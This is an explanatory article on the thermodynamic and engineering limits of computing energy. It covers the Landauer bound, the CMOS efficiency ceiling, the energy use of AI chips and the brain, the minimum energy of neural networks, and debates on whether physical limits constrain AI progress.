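The other conversion counts erasures inside the circuit. The 4-bit multiplier that Ho and colleagues used to estimate transistor counts has 16 AND gates, 8 full adders (circuits that add three bits) and 4 half adders (which add two). An 8-bit multiplier of the same design needs 64 AND gates, 48 full adders and 8 half adders. A full adder consists of five simple gates and a half adder of two, so the total is 64 + 240 + 16 = 320 gates. Each gate that switches overwrites its old output, which counts as erasing one bit. A multiplication therefore erases 32 bits if 10% of the gates switch in each operation, as Ho and colleagues assume for transistors, and 320 bits if they all switch.

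| Erasures counted per 8-bit FLOP | Landauer minimum at 300 K (joules) | Rubin's energy as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 10, from inputs and outputs | 2.9 × 10^-20 | 4.6 million |
| 32, if a tenth of the gates switch | 9.2 × 10^-20 | 1.4 million |
| 320, if every gate switches | 9.2 × 10^-19 | 140,000 |

Counting gates makes the chip look more efficient than counting inputs and outputs does, because it measures only the energy per erasure and leaves out the waste from the circuit's extra erasures. Both counts are rough. Floating-point formats reserve some bits for an exponent, which makes the multiplier smaller but requires circuits to align the numbers. Chipmakers also count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two FLOPs, although the addition needs fewer gates.

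Neither count is a strict physical minimum. A multiplication that keeps both inputs loses no information, and neural networks keep their weights. Ten erasures per FLOP is a reasonable figure for a machine that discards intermediate results, but a reversible machine could make fewer.

The gap is even larger if one counts only the final answer. *Photons = Tokens* puts current AI hardware 10^19 to 10^20 times above the thermodynamic limit. It gives an energy use of 5 × 10^-4 watt-hours, or 1.8 joules, per token, the piece of text a language model produces in one step. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 17 bits, and erasing 17 bits takes at least 4.9 × 10^-20 joules, which gives a ratio in that range. The model performs around 10^12 FLOPs to choose the token, so the ratio compares current hardware with a machine that could do all this work reversibly and erase only the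 result. For a single switching operation in a CMOS gate, *Photons = Tokens* gives a gap of 10^3 to 10^6.

### Where the energy goes

Arithmetic accounts for part of a chip's energy use. Ho and colleagues estimate that the arithmetic for a 16-bit FLOP takes about 150 femtojoules in modern hardware, roughly a fifth of what the H100 uses per FLOP. Sending one bit across a chip takes about 600 femtojoules, and reading one bit from external memory takes about 5,000.

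Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TokenJoule*, present a model that predicts the energy of an AI workload by adding up these parts. It multiplies the number of operations of each kind by the energy of one such operation, then adds the power the chip draws when idle multiplied by the running time. For the A100, the H100's predecessor, its predictions were within about 3% to 7% of measured energy on average. The energies come from published tests of the chip's components:

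| Operation on an A100 | Energy (picojoules) |
|---|---|
| One 16-bit FLOP in a matrix unit | 0.70 |
| One 16-bit FLOP in a general-purpose unit | 13 |
| Fetching a 16-bit number from memory beside the cores | 25 |
| Fetching it from the chip's shared cache | 75 |
| Fetching it from external memory | 210 |
| Sending it to another GPU | 128 |

Matrix units, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, use energy more efficiently than general-purpose units, partly because many multiplications share the same control circuits. They can also reuse each number many times after fetching it. Multiplying by a weight and adding the product to a running total takes two FLOPs, or 1.4 picojoules, while fetching the weight from external memory takes 150 times as much. A language model that serves one user at a time has to fetch nearly every weight it uses for each new token, so memory access uses most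 of the energy. When the model serves 150 users together, each fetched weight is used in 150 multiplications, so the arithmetic and the fetching use equal energy.

Serving small groups of users also wastes energy on padding. The A100's matrix units work on blocks of a fixed size, and the chip fills the empty places with zeros. Karfakis and colleagues found that this padding could raise the number of FLOPs performed to 64 times the number needed. It did not slow the chip down, because the chip was already waiting for memory, but it took up to a fifth of the energy that the chip's activity used. Measured runs that lasted about the same time differed in energy use by a factor of up to 6.6.

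Fetching one bit from the A100's external memory takes 13.1 picojoules, or 4.6 billion times kT ln 2, although there is no minimum amount of heat that moving a bit must release. The memory and its link use about 4.6 picojoules of this, and moving the bit through the processor uses the other 8.5. The energy is large because CMOS charges each wire to the full supply voltage and then discards the charge. Ho and colleagues give the capacitance of on-chip wires as about 2 picofarads per centimetre, so a one-millimetre wire at 0.7 volts stores ½CV² = 49 femtojoules. Making transistors smaller shortens the wires between neighbours but hardly changes the capacitance per centimetre, which stayed at about 2 picofarads in industry roadmaps from 2007 to 2022. In 2004, one study already attributed about half of switching energy to wires.

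Roadmaps in the early 2000s predicted that leakage would overtake switching as the largest loss by the end of the decade. Manufacturers prevented this by wrapping the controlling electrode around a raised fin of silicon, which blocks the leakage current much better. Ho and colleagues cite transistors of this kind that leak 2 × 10^-13 amperes each, so 80 billion of them would waste only about 0.01 watts. Transistors built for speed leak more, but a 2014 study still attributed less than 2% of a processor's energy to leakage.

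### A forecast ceiling for CMOS

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu's 2023 estimate of the best efficiency CMOS can reach is a forecast built on assumptions about future engineering. Their model has one term for switching transistors and one for charging wires:

energy per FLOP = Q × N + C × L × N_w × V².

They gave each quantity a range, all for 4-bit operations:

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
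| Q, energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10^-20 J | 10^-18 J |
| N, transistor switches per FLOP | 30 | 3,000 |
| C, wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10^-11 F | 2 × 10^-10 F |
| L, average length of a wire | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| N_w, wires charged per FLOP | 30 | 3,000 |
| V, supply voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

The low end of the capacitance range assumes a tenfold improvement in a figure that has barely changed in fifteen years. The lowest voltage is well above the 36-millivolt minimum for an ideal inverter. The shortest wire length assumes transistors with gates about half a nanometre wide, roughly the distance over which silicon's crystal pattern repeats.

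A computer drew many random values from these ranges, treating each order of magnitude within a range as equally likely. The geometric mean of the results was 4.7 × 10^15 FLOPs per joule, or 0.21 femtojoules per FLOP. One standard deviation either way is a factor of five. The wire term is the less certain of the two: its ranges multiply out to anything from about 2 × 10^13 to 10^19 FLOPs per joule. (The paper's own summary gives 1.3 × 10^18 as the upper end, which is ten times too low for the ranges it lists.)

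The paper also gives kT ln 2 at 300 K as 4 × 10^-21 joules, which is the value of kT. The error hardly matters, because the next step raises the figure by one to two orders of magnitude for reliability.

To compare the ceiling with the H100, Ho and colleagues divided it by 16 to allow for the larger multiplier, and got 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit FLOPs per joule. The H100 achieves 1.4 × 10^12, so a 207-fold improvement is possible. Given the factor-of-five uncertainty in either direction, the possible improvement is between about 40-fold and 1,000-fold.

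Chips have closed very little of that gap since 2022. The Rubin performs 1.7 to 2.2 × 10^12 16-bit FLOPs per joule, depending on its power, which is only 1.2 to 1.6 times as many as the H100. This reduces the remaining factor from 207 to between 130 and 170. Comparing 4-bit operations directly gives a larger factor of 240 to 310. The results differ because the scaling rule predicts that the Rubin should be sixteen times as fast at 4 bits as at 16, but it is less than nine times as fast. Data movement and control circuits do not shrink as quickly as multipliers do as precision falls.

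*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the floor for CMOS much higher, at around 100 femtojoules per operation, and partly credits the figure to Ho and colleagues, whose central estimate is nearly 500 times lower for 4-bit operations and 30 times lower for 16-bit ones. The newest chips already use less than 100 femtojoules for a 4-bit FLOP, so that floor cannot apply to every number format.

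Even a chip at the central ceiling would be far from the Landauer bound. It would use 0.21 femtojoules, about 74,000 times kT ln 2, for an operation that takes in two 4-bit numbers and outputs one. Closing most of that gap would require recovering the charge on each wire, which the model's assumptions exclude.

### How fast efficiency is improving

The energy needed for a useful computation has fallen by more than twelve orders of magnitude since the 1940s, when the ENIAC computer used about 100 joules per operation. Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher cited by Ho and colleagues, found that efficiency doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and every 2.7 years after that.

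AI chips have improved faster than this recent trend. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, studied Nvidia's best data-centre GPU of each year and found that 16-bit FLOPs per watt grew by 55% a year, doubling every 1.57 years. Memory bandwidth per watt grew by only 19% a year, so the energy efficiency of supplying data has improved more slowly than that of arithmetic.

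Part of the long-run growth in efficiency came from changes that designers can make only once. Matrix units, introduced in 2017, gave one large jump, and each shorter number format gave another. From the H100 to the Rubin, efficiency rose by 5–12% a year for 16-bit numbers but by 28–36% a year for 8-bit ones. Formats cannot keep halving, since they have already reached 4 bits. In 2026 lecture slides at Stanford, the computer architect John Hennessy noted that the peak speed of chips was still growing but that speed per watt lagged behind, and that designers had already made most of the easy gains from specialised hardware.

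*What's next for computing?* (Koomey, 2026) presents the first public results from a processor database that Koomey built with colleagues at MIT, covering 1975 to 2025. They show that the number of transistors on a CPU, an ordinary general-purpose processor, has fallen behind a doubling every two years. The published graph shows transistor counts rather than energy use, so it is only indirect evidence about efficiency. If chips gain fewer transistors each year, designers have less scope to save energy by adding specialised circuits.

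Whole systems can improve faster than their chips. NVIDIA claims up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt for Vera Rubin as for the previous generation on one large model, although each GPU performs only about four times as many 4-bit FLOPs per second and draws more power. AMD (2026) estimates that its systems had become four times as efficient by mid-2026, toward a goal of twenty times by 2030. These are the makers' own figures for chosen workloads. Karfakis and colleagues explain how such gains can arise. In their simulations, doubling a chip's memory, bandwidth or speed saved at most 6% of the energy if operators kept the same configuration. When operators also changed the batch sizes and how the model was divided among chips, the savings reached 31%.

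If 16-bit efficiency grew 40% a year, it would reach the central CMOS ceiling in about fifteen years. At 12% a year, the best estimate of its growth over the last four years, it would take more than forty years.

### What 20 watts could pay for

The human brain uses about 20 watts. At body temperature, 310 K, the Landauer bound is 2.97 × 10^-21 joules per random bit erased, so 20 watts could power at most about 7 × 10^21 erasures per second.

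In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith used this figure as an upper limit. If the brain erases at least one bit for every FLOP a computer would need to do the same work, then 7 × 10^21 FLOPs per second is enough to match it. Physics does not guarantee this premise. A planet erases no bits as it orbits the Sun, yet a computer needs many FLOPs to predict its path. The premise is more plausible for the brain, where every signal releases heat and the noise inside a neuron soon wipes out the fine detail of its earlier states.

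The limit is also very loose. Carlsmith made another estimate by counting signals. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another, and a neuron fires an average of 0.1 to 1 times per second. That makes 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic signals per second. At 1 to 100 FLOPs per signal, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOPs per second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would suffice, and put the chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 at less than 10%.

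How the brain compares with a chip depends on which of these estimates is right. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) calls biological intelligence orders of magnitude more efficient than AI, comparing the brain's 20 watts with the megawatt-hours used in a large training run. But if the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOPs per second, it uses 20 femtojoules for each, and the Rubin uses only five to seven times as much for an 8-bit FLOP. At 10^17, the Rubin uses at least 500 times as much as the brain, and at 10^13 the Rubin is more efficient. These ratios compare only energy per operation, and whether a chip could do what a brain does with the same number of operations depends on the software.

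### Computing and signalling in the cortex

Most of the 20 watts does not go to computing. In *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex, but both costs are needed to predict synapse number* (2021), William Levy and Victoria Calvert used published measurements of the brain's metabolism to estimate where the energy goes. The 20 watts is the energy in the glucose the brain takes up. Much of it becomes heat when cells convert glucose into ATP, the molecule that powers their work, and a good deal of the rest goes to parts of the brain outside the cortex and to keeping cells alive.

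Levy and Calvert defined computation as the process by which a neuron combines its incoming signals until it reaches the threshold for firing. In the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, this takes about 0.1 watts. Communication, meaning the pulses that travel along nerve fibres and the release of chemicals at synapses, takes about 3.5 watts. Like AI chips, the brain therefore uses far more energy to move information than to combine it.

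If only the 0.1 watts counted, the limit on erasures would fall from 7 × 10^21 to about 3 × 10^19 per second. Levy and Calvert also found that a neuron uses about 10^8 times the lowest energy that physics allows for the information it computes.

*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that the brain computes and communicates with only 1.26 times the Landauer minimum energy. Its model puts the brain's maximum capacity at 6.24 × 10^18 operations per second, and it assumes that each operation erases 128 bits, as if discarding two 64-bit numbers. That gives a minimum of 2.37 watts, against about 3 watts actually used. The result depends almost entirely on the assumed 128 erasures. Ho and colleagues note that existing estimates put the precision of the brain's operations at around 4 bits. With 4-bit numbers, the minimum falls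 to 0.15 watts and the ratio rises to 20, even if one accepts an operation rate thousands of times higher than Carlsmith's count of synaptic signals.

### Is the brain near its limits?

Eliezer Yudkowsky estimated in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that the brain's computation is roughly half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit, because neurons have to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of fibre after every pulse. Jacob Cannell disagreed in *Brain Efficiency: Much More than You Wanted to Know* (2022), an essay on the forum LessWrong. He argued that the brain is near the physical limits for a conventional computer, meaning one that dissipates the energy of its bits. If so, engineers could not build a conventional machine that did the same work with much less energy.

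Cannell's case depends on the energy needed for a reliable step, which he takes to be about one electronvolt (37 kT at body temperature) rather than kT ln 2. This is close to the energy barrier that protects a bit from thermal noise. A reliable 8-bit multiplier with 320 gates would then dissipate about 12,000 kT per multiplication. The brain uses 0.1 watts for cortical computing and sends 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic signals per second, so each signal uses between 23,000 and 2.3 million kT. If a synaptic signal does about as much as an 8-bit multiplication, the brain uses between 2 and 200 times as much energy as the multiplier for the same work. Each signal also uses thousands to hundreds of thousands of times the minimum energy for erasing ten random bits, which is about 7 kT.

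*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a 2023 LessWrong reply by DaemonicSigil, argues that the one-electronvolt premise is not a law of physics, because a machine does not have to dissipate the energy that makes a bit reliable. Jun and colleagues' feedback trap experiment supports this, but only for slow erasure and without counting the energy used by the control equipment. The premise is still a fair description of machines that do dissipate that energy, as CMOS does.

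Wires matter more, because both brains and chips use most of their energy on them. Cannell models a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long and assumes that a signal uses roughly the energy of one bit to cross each tile. In this model, the energy needed to send a message grows with distance, however good the engineering. Real wires seem to fit this model. An on-chip wire charged to one volt stores about 10^-19 joules, or 0.6 electronvolts, per nanometre. In a nerve fibre 0.3 micrometres thick with no insulating sheath, each pulse moves about six million sodium ions per millimetre. Pumping them back takes about one electronvolt per nanometre, which is within a factor of two of the figure for the on-chip wire.

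The agreement arises because both kinds of wire work by charging their whole length to a voltage that can operate a switch, not because of a law about distance. Both kinds of switch, the transistor and the ion channel, need several times the thermal voltage of about 26 millivolts to respond strongly. Noise alone would permit a much smaller signal. A one-millimetre metal wire has a capacitance of 0.2 picofarads and a typical noise of 0.14 millivolts, so a swing of 3 millivolts would be easily distinguishable from it. Charging the wire to 3 millivolts takes about 200 kT, against 24 million kT at one volt. An amplifier at the far end would have to restore the signal. Present amplifiers would use up much of the saving, but they use that energy once per wire rather than once per nanometre.

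The energy needed to send a signal by light barely depends on distance. A pulse of 100 infrared photons carries about 3,000 kT and can travel about 15 kilometres along a good optical fibre before half of it is lost. However, light needs channels a few hundred nanometres wide with gaps between them, so they take up more room than electrical wires. Lasers and detectors also use far more energy than the pulse contains.

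The answer therefore depends on whether every wire must be charged to a switching voltage and whether the machine must then discard that charge. If both are true, the energy needed to move signals through a network as dense as the brain's is hard to reduce by a large factor, and Cannell is roughly right. But thermodynamics requires neither, and the minimum would be lowered by any of three changes: smaller voltage swings, light for the longer links, or circuits that recover their charge. Nobody has yet built a machine that combines all three near the brain's scale.

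## What the limits allow an AI system to do

Estimates of the gap between AI chips and the Landauer bound assume that a machine computes gate by gate and erases bits as it goes. A neural network only has to turn inputs into outputs, and some physicists have asked how little energy that would take on hardware without logic gates.

### The least energy a neural network needs

If a machine discards its input, the minimum heat it releases depends on how much information goes in and how much comes out. Suppose a network reads an image of a million random bits, outputs one of 1,024 labels and discards the image. It loses almost a million bits, so at 300 K it must release at least 2.9 × 10^-15 joules, however many FLOPs it performs. *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression* (2026) analyzes a much simpler model, which multiplies one number by one weight. The product is as unpredictable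 as the original number, so the minimum heat is close to zero. Rounding can still give two inputs the same output, which discards a little information.

Tkachenko (2025), in *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference*, looked at the steps inside the network. A physical medium that mixes beams of light could in principle do each layer's multiplying and adding reversibly, so Tkachenko assigned no minimum energy to them. The nonlinear step that follows, such as replacing negative results with zero, leaves each neuron on or off, and he treated this state as a bit that takes kT ln 2 to change. The minimum energy for each input is then

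E = 2kT ln 2 × aN,

where N is the number of neurons and a is the average fraction that switch off between one input and the next. The factor of 2 assumes that equally many switch on. In a network of a million neurons where 5% switch off each time, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^-16 joules. If each neuron has a thousand inputs, a digital chip that erased ten bits per FLOP would need at least 200,000 times as much.

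This bound does not hold for every machine, because a reversible computer could undo the nonlinear steps by running backwards. Tkachenko has since replaced it. The revised paper, *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks*, describes a network in which each neuron's value is the position of a moving part. Springs pull each layer toward the values set by the previous layer. For any input, only one arrangement leaves every spring relaxed, and that arrangement gives the network's output.

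When the input changes slowly, the network's parts move from one relaxed arrangement to another. All these arrangements have the same free energy, so the change takes no net work, even though the network includes nonlinear steps. The Landauer bound does not apply because the network has only one stable state for each input, whereas a stored bit needs two.

Friction makes faster operation use more energy. At the highest speed at which the network still settles on the right answer, Tkachenko finds a minimum of about kT for each value in the widest layer. This minimum does not depend on the number of weights, because the weights are built into the springs and do not move during operation. Training does change the weights. Thermal motion makes each weight fluctuate, and a learned value can be distinguished from these fluctuations only if learning it releases a few kT. Slower training does not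 remove this requirement.

Tkachenko compares these results with the energy per token, in joules, that current hardware uses to answer questions with a 65-billion-parameter model and to train a 671-billion-parameter model. The figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude.

| | Present hardware | Landauer bound for 16-bit digital arithmetic | Spring network, very slow | Spring network, full speed |
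|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering | 1 | 10^-8 | 0 | 10^-14 |
| Training | 0.1 | 10^-8 | 10^-22 | 10^-14 |

At full speed, training on 15 trillion tokens would take less than a joule. Nobody knows how to build such a machine. Tkachenko tested the theory by simulating a network with 1,510 parameters that read handwritten digits. In slow runs the work came within 4% of the predicted minimum, and accuracy fell to chance when the work was too small to stand out from thermal noise. The theory leaves out attention and normalisation, which language models rely on, as well as the energy needed to supply data, read the answer and hold the weights in place after training. The settling time also grows at least as fast as the square of the number of layers. The result suggests that the arithmetic in a neural network does not itself have a large minimum energy.

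### Learning in bits per joule

Energy per FLOP is a poor measure of how much a system learns. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* therefore proposes two other measures. The first is the information a system gains about its environment per unit of energy used. The second is the system's control per unit of energy used, where control means how much information its actions can convey to its later observations. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) lists several related proposals, including a ratio of watts to a score for intelligent behaviour.

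At 300 K, a system can learn at most 1/(kT ln 2), or 3.5 × 10^20, bits per joule. This limit applies only if the energy total includes what is needed to prepare blank memory. A machine given memory that is already blank could copy data into it reversibly and gain information for almost no energy, just as a Maxwell's demon with a blank tape can appear to get free work.

If the 671 billion parameters in Tkachenko's example have 8 bits each, they can hold at most 5.4 × 10^12 bits. Training at 0.1 joules per token takes about 1.5 × 10^12 joules, so the model learns at most roughly 3.6 bits per joule, about 20 orders of magnitude below the ceiling. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* treats the ceiling as a conceptual yardstick and recommends the measures mainly for comparing systems on the same task.

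The minimum energy needed to train a model also depends on the training method. *Minimal-Dissipation Learning for Energy-Based Models* (2025) derives lower bounds on the energy needed to train energy-based models, a class of generative models that learn by drawing random samples while their parameters change. The schedule of parameter changes that wastes the least work also introduces the least bias into what the model learns, so saving energy need not make these models less accurate.

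### A training run of 10^29 FLOPs

Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2025 that training GPT-6 would take 10^29 FLOPs. The energy this requires depends on the hardware:

| Hardware | FLOPs per joule | Energy for 10^29 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin, 8-bit, at half its peak speed and 2,300 W | 3.8 × 10^12 | 7.3 TWh |
| The round figure that Davidson and colleagues used | 10^13 | 2.8 TWh |
| Ho and colleagues' central ceiling for 16-bit CMOS | 2.9 × 10^14 | 96 GWh |
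| Landauer bound at 300 K, with 10 erasures per FLOP | 3.5 × 10^19 | 800 kWh |

Condon and colleagues report an International Energy Agency estimate that data centres used 485 TWh in 2025 and will use about 950 TWh in 2030. A run that used 2.8 TWh would account for 0.6% of the 2025 total. At the Landauer bound, the same run would use as much energy as a human brain does in four and a half years.

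### What sunlight would pay for

A civilisation's energy supply also sets a maximum rate of erasure. Tkachenko puts the energy that human technology uses at about 20 terawatts and the sunlight that Earth's surface absorbs at about 100 petawatts, or 10^17 watts. If all of this energy became work and the machines released their heat at 300 K, it would pay for the following rates:

| Source | Power (watts) | Erasures per second | FLOPs per second at 10 erasures each |
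|---|---|---|---|
| Present human technology | 2 × 10^13 | 7 × 10^33 | 7 × 10^32 |
| Sunlight absorbed at Earth's surface | 10^17 | 3.5 × 10^37 | 3.5 × 10^36 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^47 | 1.3 × 10^46 |

Tkachenko gives a slightly higher figure for sunlight on Earth, 5 × 10^37 bits per second. He uses the temperature at which Earth radiates to space, about 254 K, and counts the entropy of the radiation directly instead of first turning sunlight into work.

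If a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOPs per second, sunlight at Earth's surface could in principle power as much computation as 3.5 × 10^21 brains do, or more than 400 billion brains for every living person. The 10^29-FLOP training run would need 29 billionths of a second of that sunlight.

An AI system also has to get rid of its waste heat. A shell that radiated the Sun's whole output into space at 300 K would need a radius about 1.7 times Earth's distance from the Sun. On Earth, a petawatt of fusion power would add about 2 watts of heat per square metre of the planet's surface, roughly the warming effect of all the carbon dioxide that people have added to the air. Solar panels mostly use energy that would have become heat anyway, so they could supply much more power for the same warming.

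### Waiting for a colder universe

The Landauer bound is proportional to temperature, and the universe is cooling as it expands. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) argue in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that an advanced civilisation might therefore store its energy and wait. The radiation that fills space is now at 2.7 K and will approach a final temperature of about 2.7 × 10^-30 K in 1.4 trillion years. A joule would then be enough for about 10^30 times as many erasures. Waiting would help even a civilisation with reversible computers, because they still have to erase their errors. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that such waiting might explain why nobody has seen signs of aliens.

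Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that a machine can send its entropy into any matter that is not yet in equilibrium, instead of into the background radiation. For example, a kilogram of water at 320 K and another at 280 K could power the erasure of about 1.9 × 10^24 bits and absorb the resulting entropy by the time both reached 300 K. This number does not depend on the temperature of outer space, so the machine gains nothing by waiting for space to cool.

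Waiting helps only after a civilisation has used up all such differences within the matter it can reach. If that matter has a constant heat capacity C and a temperature T_R, and the sky is at T, the matter can then power

N = (C/k ln 2) × [T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)]

further erasures. Matter at 300 K could power about 1,060 times as many under a sky at 0.003 K as under one at 3 K. A civilisation that used up each small temperature difference as it appeared would lose this gain. Bennett and colleagues add that it could avoid even this wait by enclosing some of the background radiation in a container and using it as a second body, for as long as it had spare matter to build containers. Their reply is convincing because it follows from the second law, from which the Landauer bound itself comes. Stars and planets are far from equilibrium, so the 10^30 multiplier gives no reason to postpone computing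 now.

### Trying every key

Some calculations would take far more energy than the Sun can supply. A 256-bit encryption key has 2^256 possible values, or 1.2 × 10^77. A machine that erased just one bit for each value would release at least 3.3 × 10^56 joules at 300 K. The Sun would take 2.7 × 10^22 years to supply that much, about two trillion times the present age of the universe. No AI, however intelligent, can find such a key by trying every value on an irreversible machine.

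The energy needed depends heavily on the key's length. By the same calculation, trying every 128-bit key would take 270 TWh, which sunlight delivers to Earth's surface in about ten seconds. Testing a key takes thousands of operations, so both figures are far too low for a real machine.

A reversible machine could avoid the erasures, but it would still need time to test the keys. A quantum computer could use Grover's algorithm, which finds a 256-bit key in roughly 2^128 steps. At a billion steps per second, one machine would take nearly 10^22 years. Dividing the search among a million machines would make it only a thousand times faster.

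All these calculations assume that the machine searches without any clue to the answer. A combination lock with 77 dials of ten digits each has almost as many settings as a 256-bit key. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, a thief can set the dials one at a time and needs at most 770 trials. Each trial takes no more energy than it would on a silent lock, but each click rules out nine-tenths of the remaining settings. Cryptographers try to design ciphers that give no such clues, but nobody has proved that the ciphers in common use give none.

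Shortcuts have greatly reduced the energy needed for other problems. Finding a factor of an 829-bit number by trying every possible divisor could take about 10^124 trials, but in 2020 researchers factored one with the equivalent of one processor core running for about 2,700 years. Go has about 2 × 10^170 legal positions, too many for any machine to list, but since 2016 programs have beaten the best human players after examining a tiny fraction of them. A physical limit on one calculation therefore establishes a limit on what an AI can achieve only if someone also proves that every other method needs at least as much calculation.

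### How much room for improvement is left

Davidson and colleagues used physical limits to estimate how far AI could advance if AI systems did the research and built the hardware. They measured progress in *effective compute*, which counts better software as additional computation. They did not account for limits imposed by people, such as regulation.

| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude | Main assumption |
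|---|---|---|
| Software | about 13 | Training can become far more efficient than human learning |
| Chip efficiency | about 6 | Chips can approach the Landauer bound |
| Chip production on Earth | about 5 | AI gets 100 times its present share of a 3,000-fold larger energy supply |
| Chip production in space | about 9 more | Machines capture all the Sun's energy |

The total is about 24 orders of magnitude on Earth and 33 with the whole Sun. These figures come from a research note. Its authors describe it as rough and have limited confidence in its methods.

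The software figure is the largest and the least certain. It starts from an estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes 10^24 FLOPs, five orders of magnitude less than the 10^29 forecast for training GPT-6. The lifetime figure matches about 30 years at 10^15 FLOPs per second, and estimates of the brain's rate range at least a hundredfold in either direction. The calculation also assumes that a FLOP in GPT-6 is about as useful as one in a brain. It then adds another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for better data and better algorithms than the brain's, citing a forecast that Davidson had not yet published, and takes the midpoint. No law of physics sets any of these numbers. The first step also has the strange result that a more wasteful training run would appear to leave more room for improvement.

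OpenAI has since released GPT-6, so an estimate of the computation it used should replace the extrapolation. The chip figure is less outdated, since the Rubin's 8-bit peak is close to the assumed efficiency. CMOS could achieve about two of the six orders of magnitude, but the other four would require machines that nobody has built.

The production figure is easier to compare with the sunlight Earth absorbs. By one estimate, AI used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, or about 4 to 11 gigawatts on average. Multiplying this by 300,000 gives 1 to 3 petawatts, which is 1% to 3% of the sunlight absorbed at Earth's surface. Solar panels with 20% efficiency would have to cover 5% to 15% of the planet, an area equal to between a sixth and half of its land. Physics allows this, but competition for land would probably stop the expansion much earlier.

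These estimates also do not show how much more capable an AI would become with each additional order of magnitude. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that if each one brings less benefit than the last, progress could slow long before it reached a physical limit.

### Could physical limits keep AI below superhuman ability?

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that superintelligence on present semiconductor technology would need an impossible amount of power. They estimate it as

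power = P × f × G × s,

where P is the power of a brain, f is how much less efficient computers are, G is the number of brains to match and s is how far the AI must exceed them. They set P at 12 watts and s at 3, because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. For f they use 2.7 × 10^13. One brain then requires about 10^15 watts, and all 8 billion people together require 7.8 × 10^24 watts. The United States could generate about 1.2 × 10^12.

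The value of f comes from a supercomputer simulation of 10 million neurons from a mouse's cortex, which drew 270 kilowatts and took more than eight hours per simulated second. Stiefel and Coggan scaled the power up to a human brain and multiplied by 30,000 to correct for the slow speed. They accept that a machine need not copy the brain's structure, but insist that it must carry out the same amount of computation, including much of the chemistry inside neurons, and that no clever program could avoid this.

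The whole argument depends on that assumption, and the simulation cannot support it. Imitating one machine in detail on a very different one is nearly always wasteful. A person who needs ten seconds to multiply two small numbers uses about 200 joules of brain energy, while a Rubin chip needs about 10^-13. By the same reasoning, a brain would be 10^15 times less efficient than a chip. These comparisons show that brains are inefficient at arithmetic and chips are inefficient at simulating neurons, but they don't show how much energy either needs to solve a problem. Language models already do a good deal of expert work without simulating any neuron's chemistry.

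The equation gives very different results if a brain performs 10^15 FLOPs per second. A Rubin at its 8-bit peak needs about 130 watts for that rate, so f is about 11. Exceeding one brain threefold takes about 400 watts, and exceeding all 8 billion by the same factor takes about 3 terawatts, which is close to the world's average electricity use. The argument therefore counts somewhat against an AI that had to replace all human thought at once, but an AI could be superhuman without doing so. Stiefel and Coggan say that superintelligence is possible in principle and might need hardware that works more like biology.

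*The next AI winter will be due to energy costs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a more modest case. It calculates that transistors in 2020 used about 1,175 times the Landauer bound per switch, so energy efficiency could improve by only three more orders of magnitude. After that, progress would need better algorithms and might slow sharply. According to the post, this would happen in 10 to 20 years.

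The figure covers the switching of a single transistor, not a whole FLOP. One commenter noted that a games console performing 10^13 FLOPs per second on 200 watts had a much larger gap. Others replied that computers could use more power and that algorithms were already improving, citing an OpenAI finding that one image-recognition task needed 44 times less computation after seven years. The post is right that conventional chips have limited room left to improve, but reaching that limit would slow one source of progress and leave the others.

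In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell argues that AI has little scope for runaway self-improvement because the brain is already near the efficiency limit for conventional computers. If chips could instead become a million times more efficient than brains, an AI that reached human level might quickly redesign its hardware and improve far beyond that level. His premise is disputed, but even if it is true, efficiency is only one way to surpass a brain. Evolution had to build a brain that ran on about 20 watts and fitted inside a skull. A 100-megawatt site has enough power for five million such brains, and operators can copy a trained model to new chips in far less time than it takes to educate a person.

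Human brains also show what physics permits. A commenter on *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen*, another post that argues from the Landauer bound, points out that a brilliant human mind develops on at most about 3 megawatt-hours. That is enough to run a 20-watt brain for 17 years. Physical limits therefore cannot rule out a machine that learns as much from as little energy, but this does not show that anyone knows how to build one.

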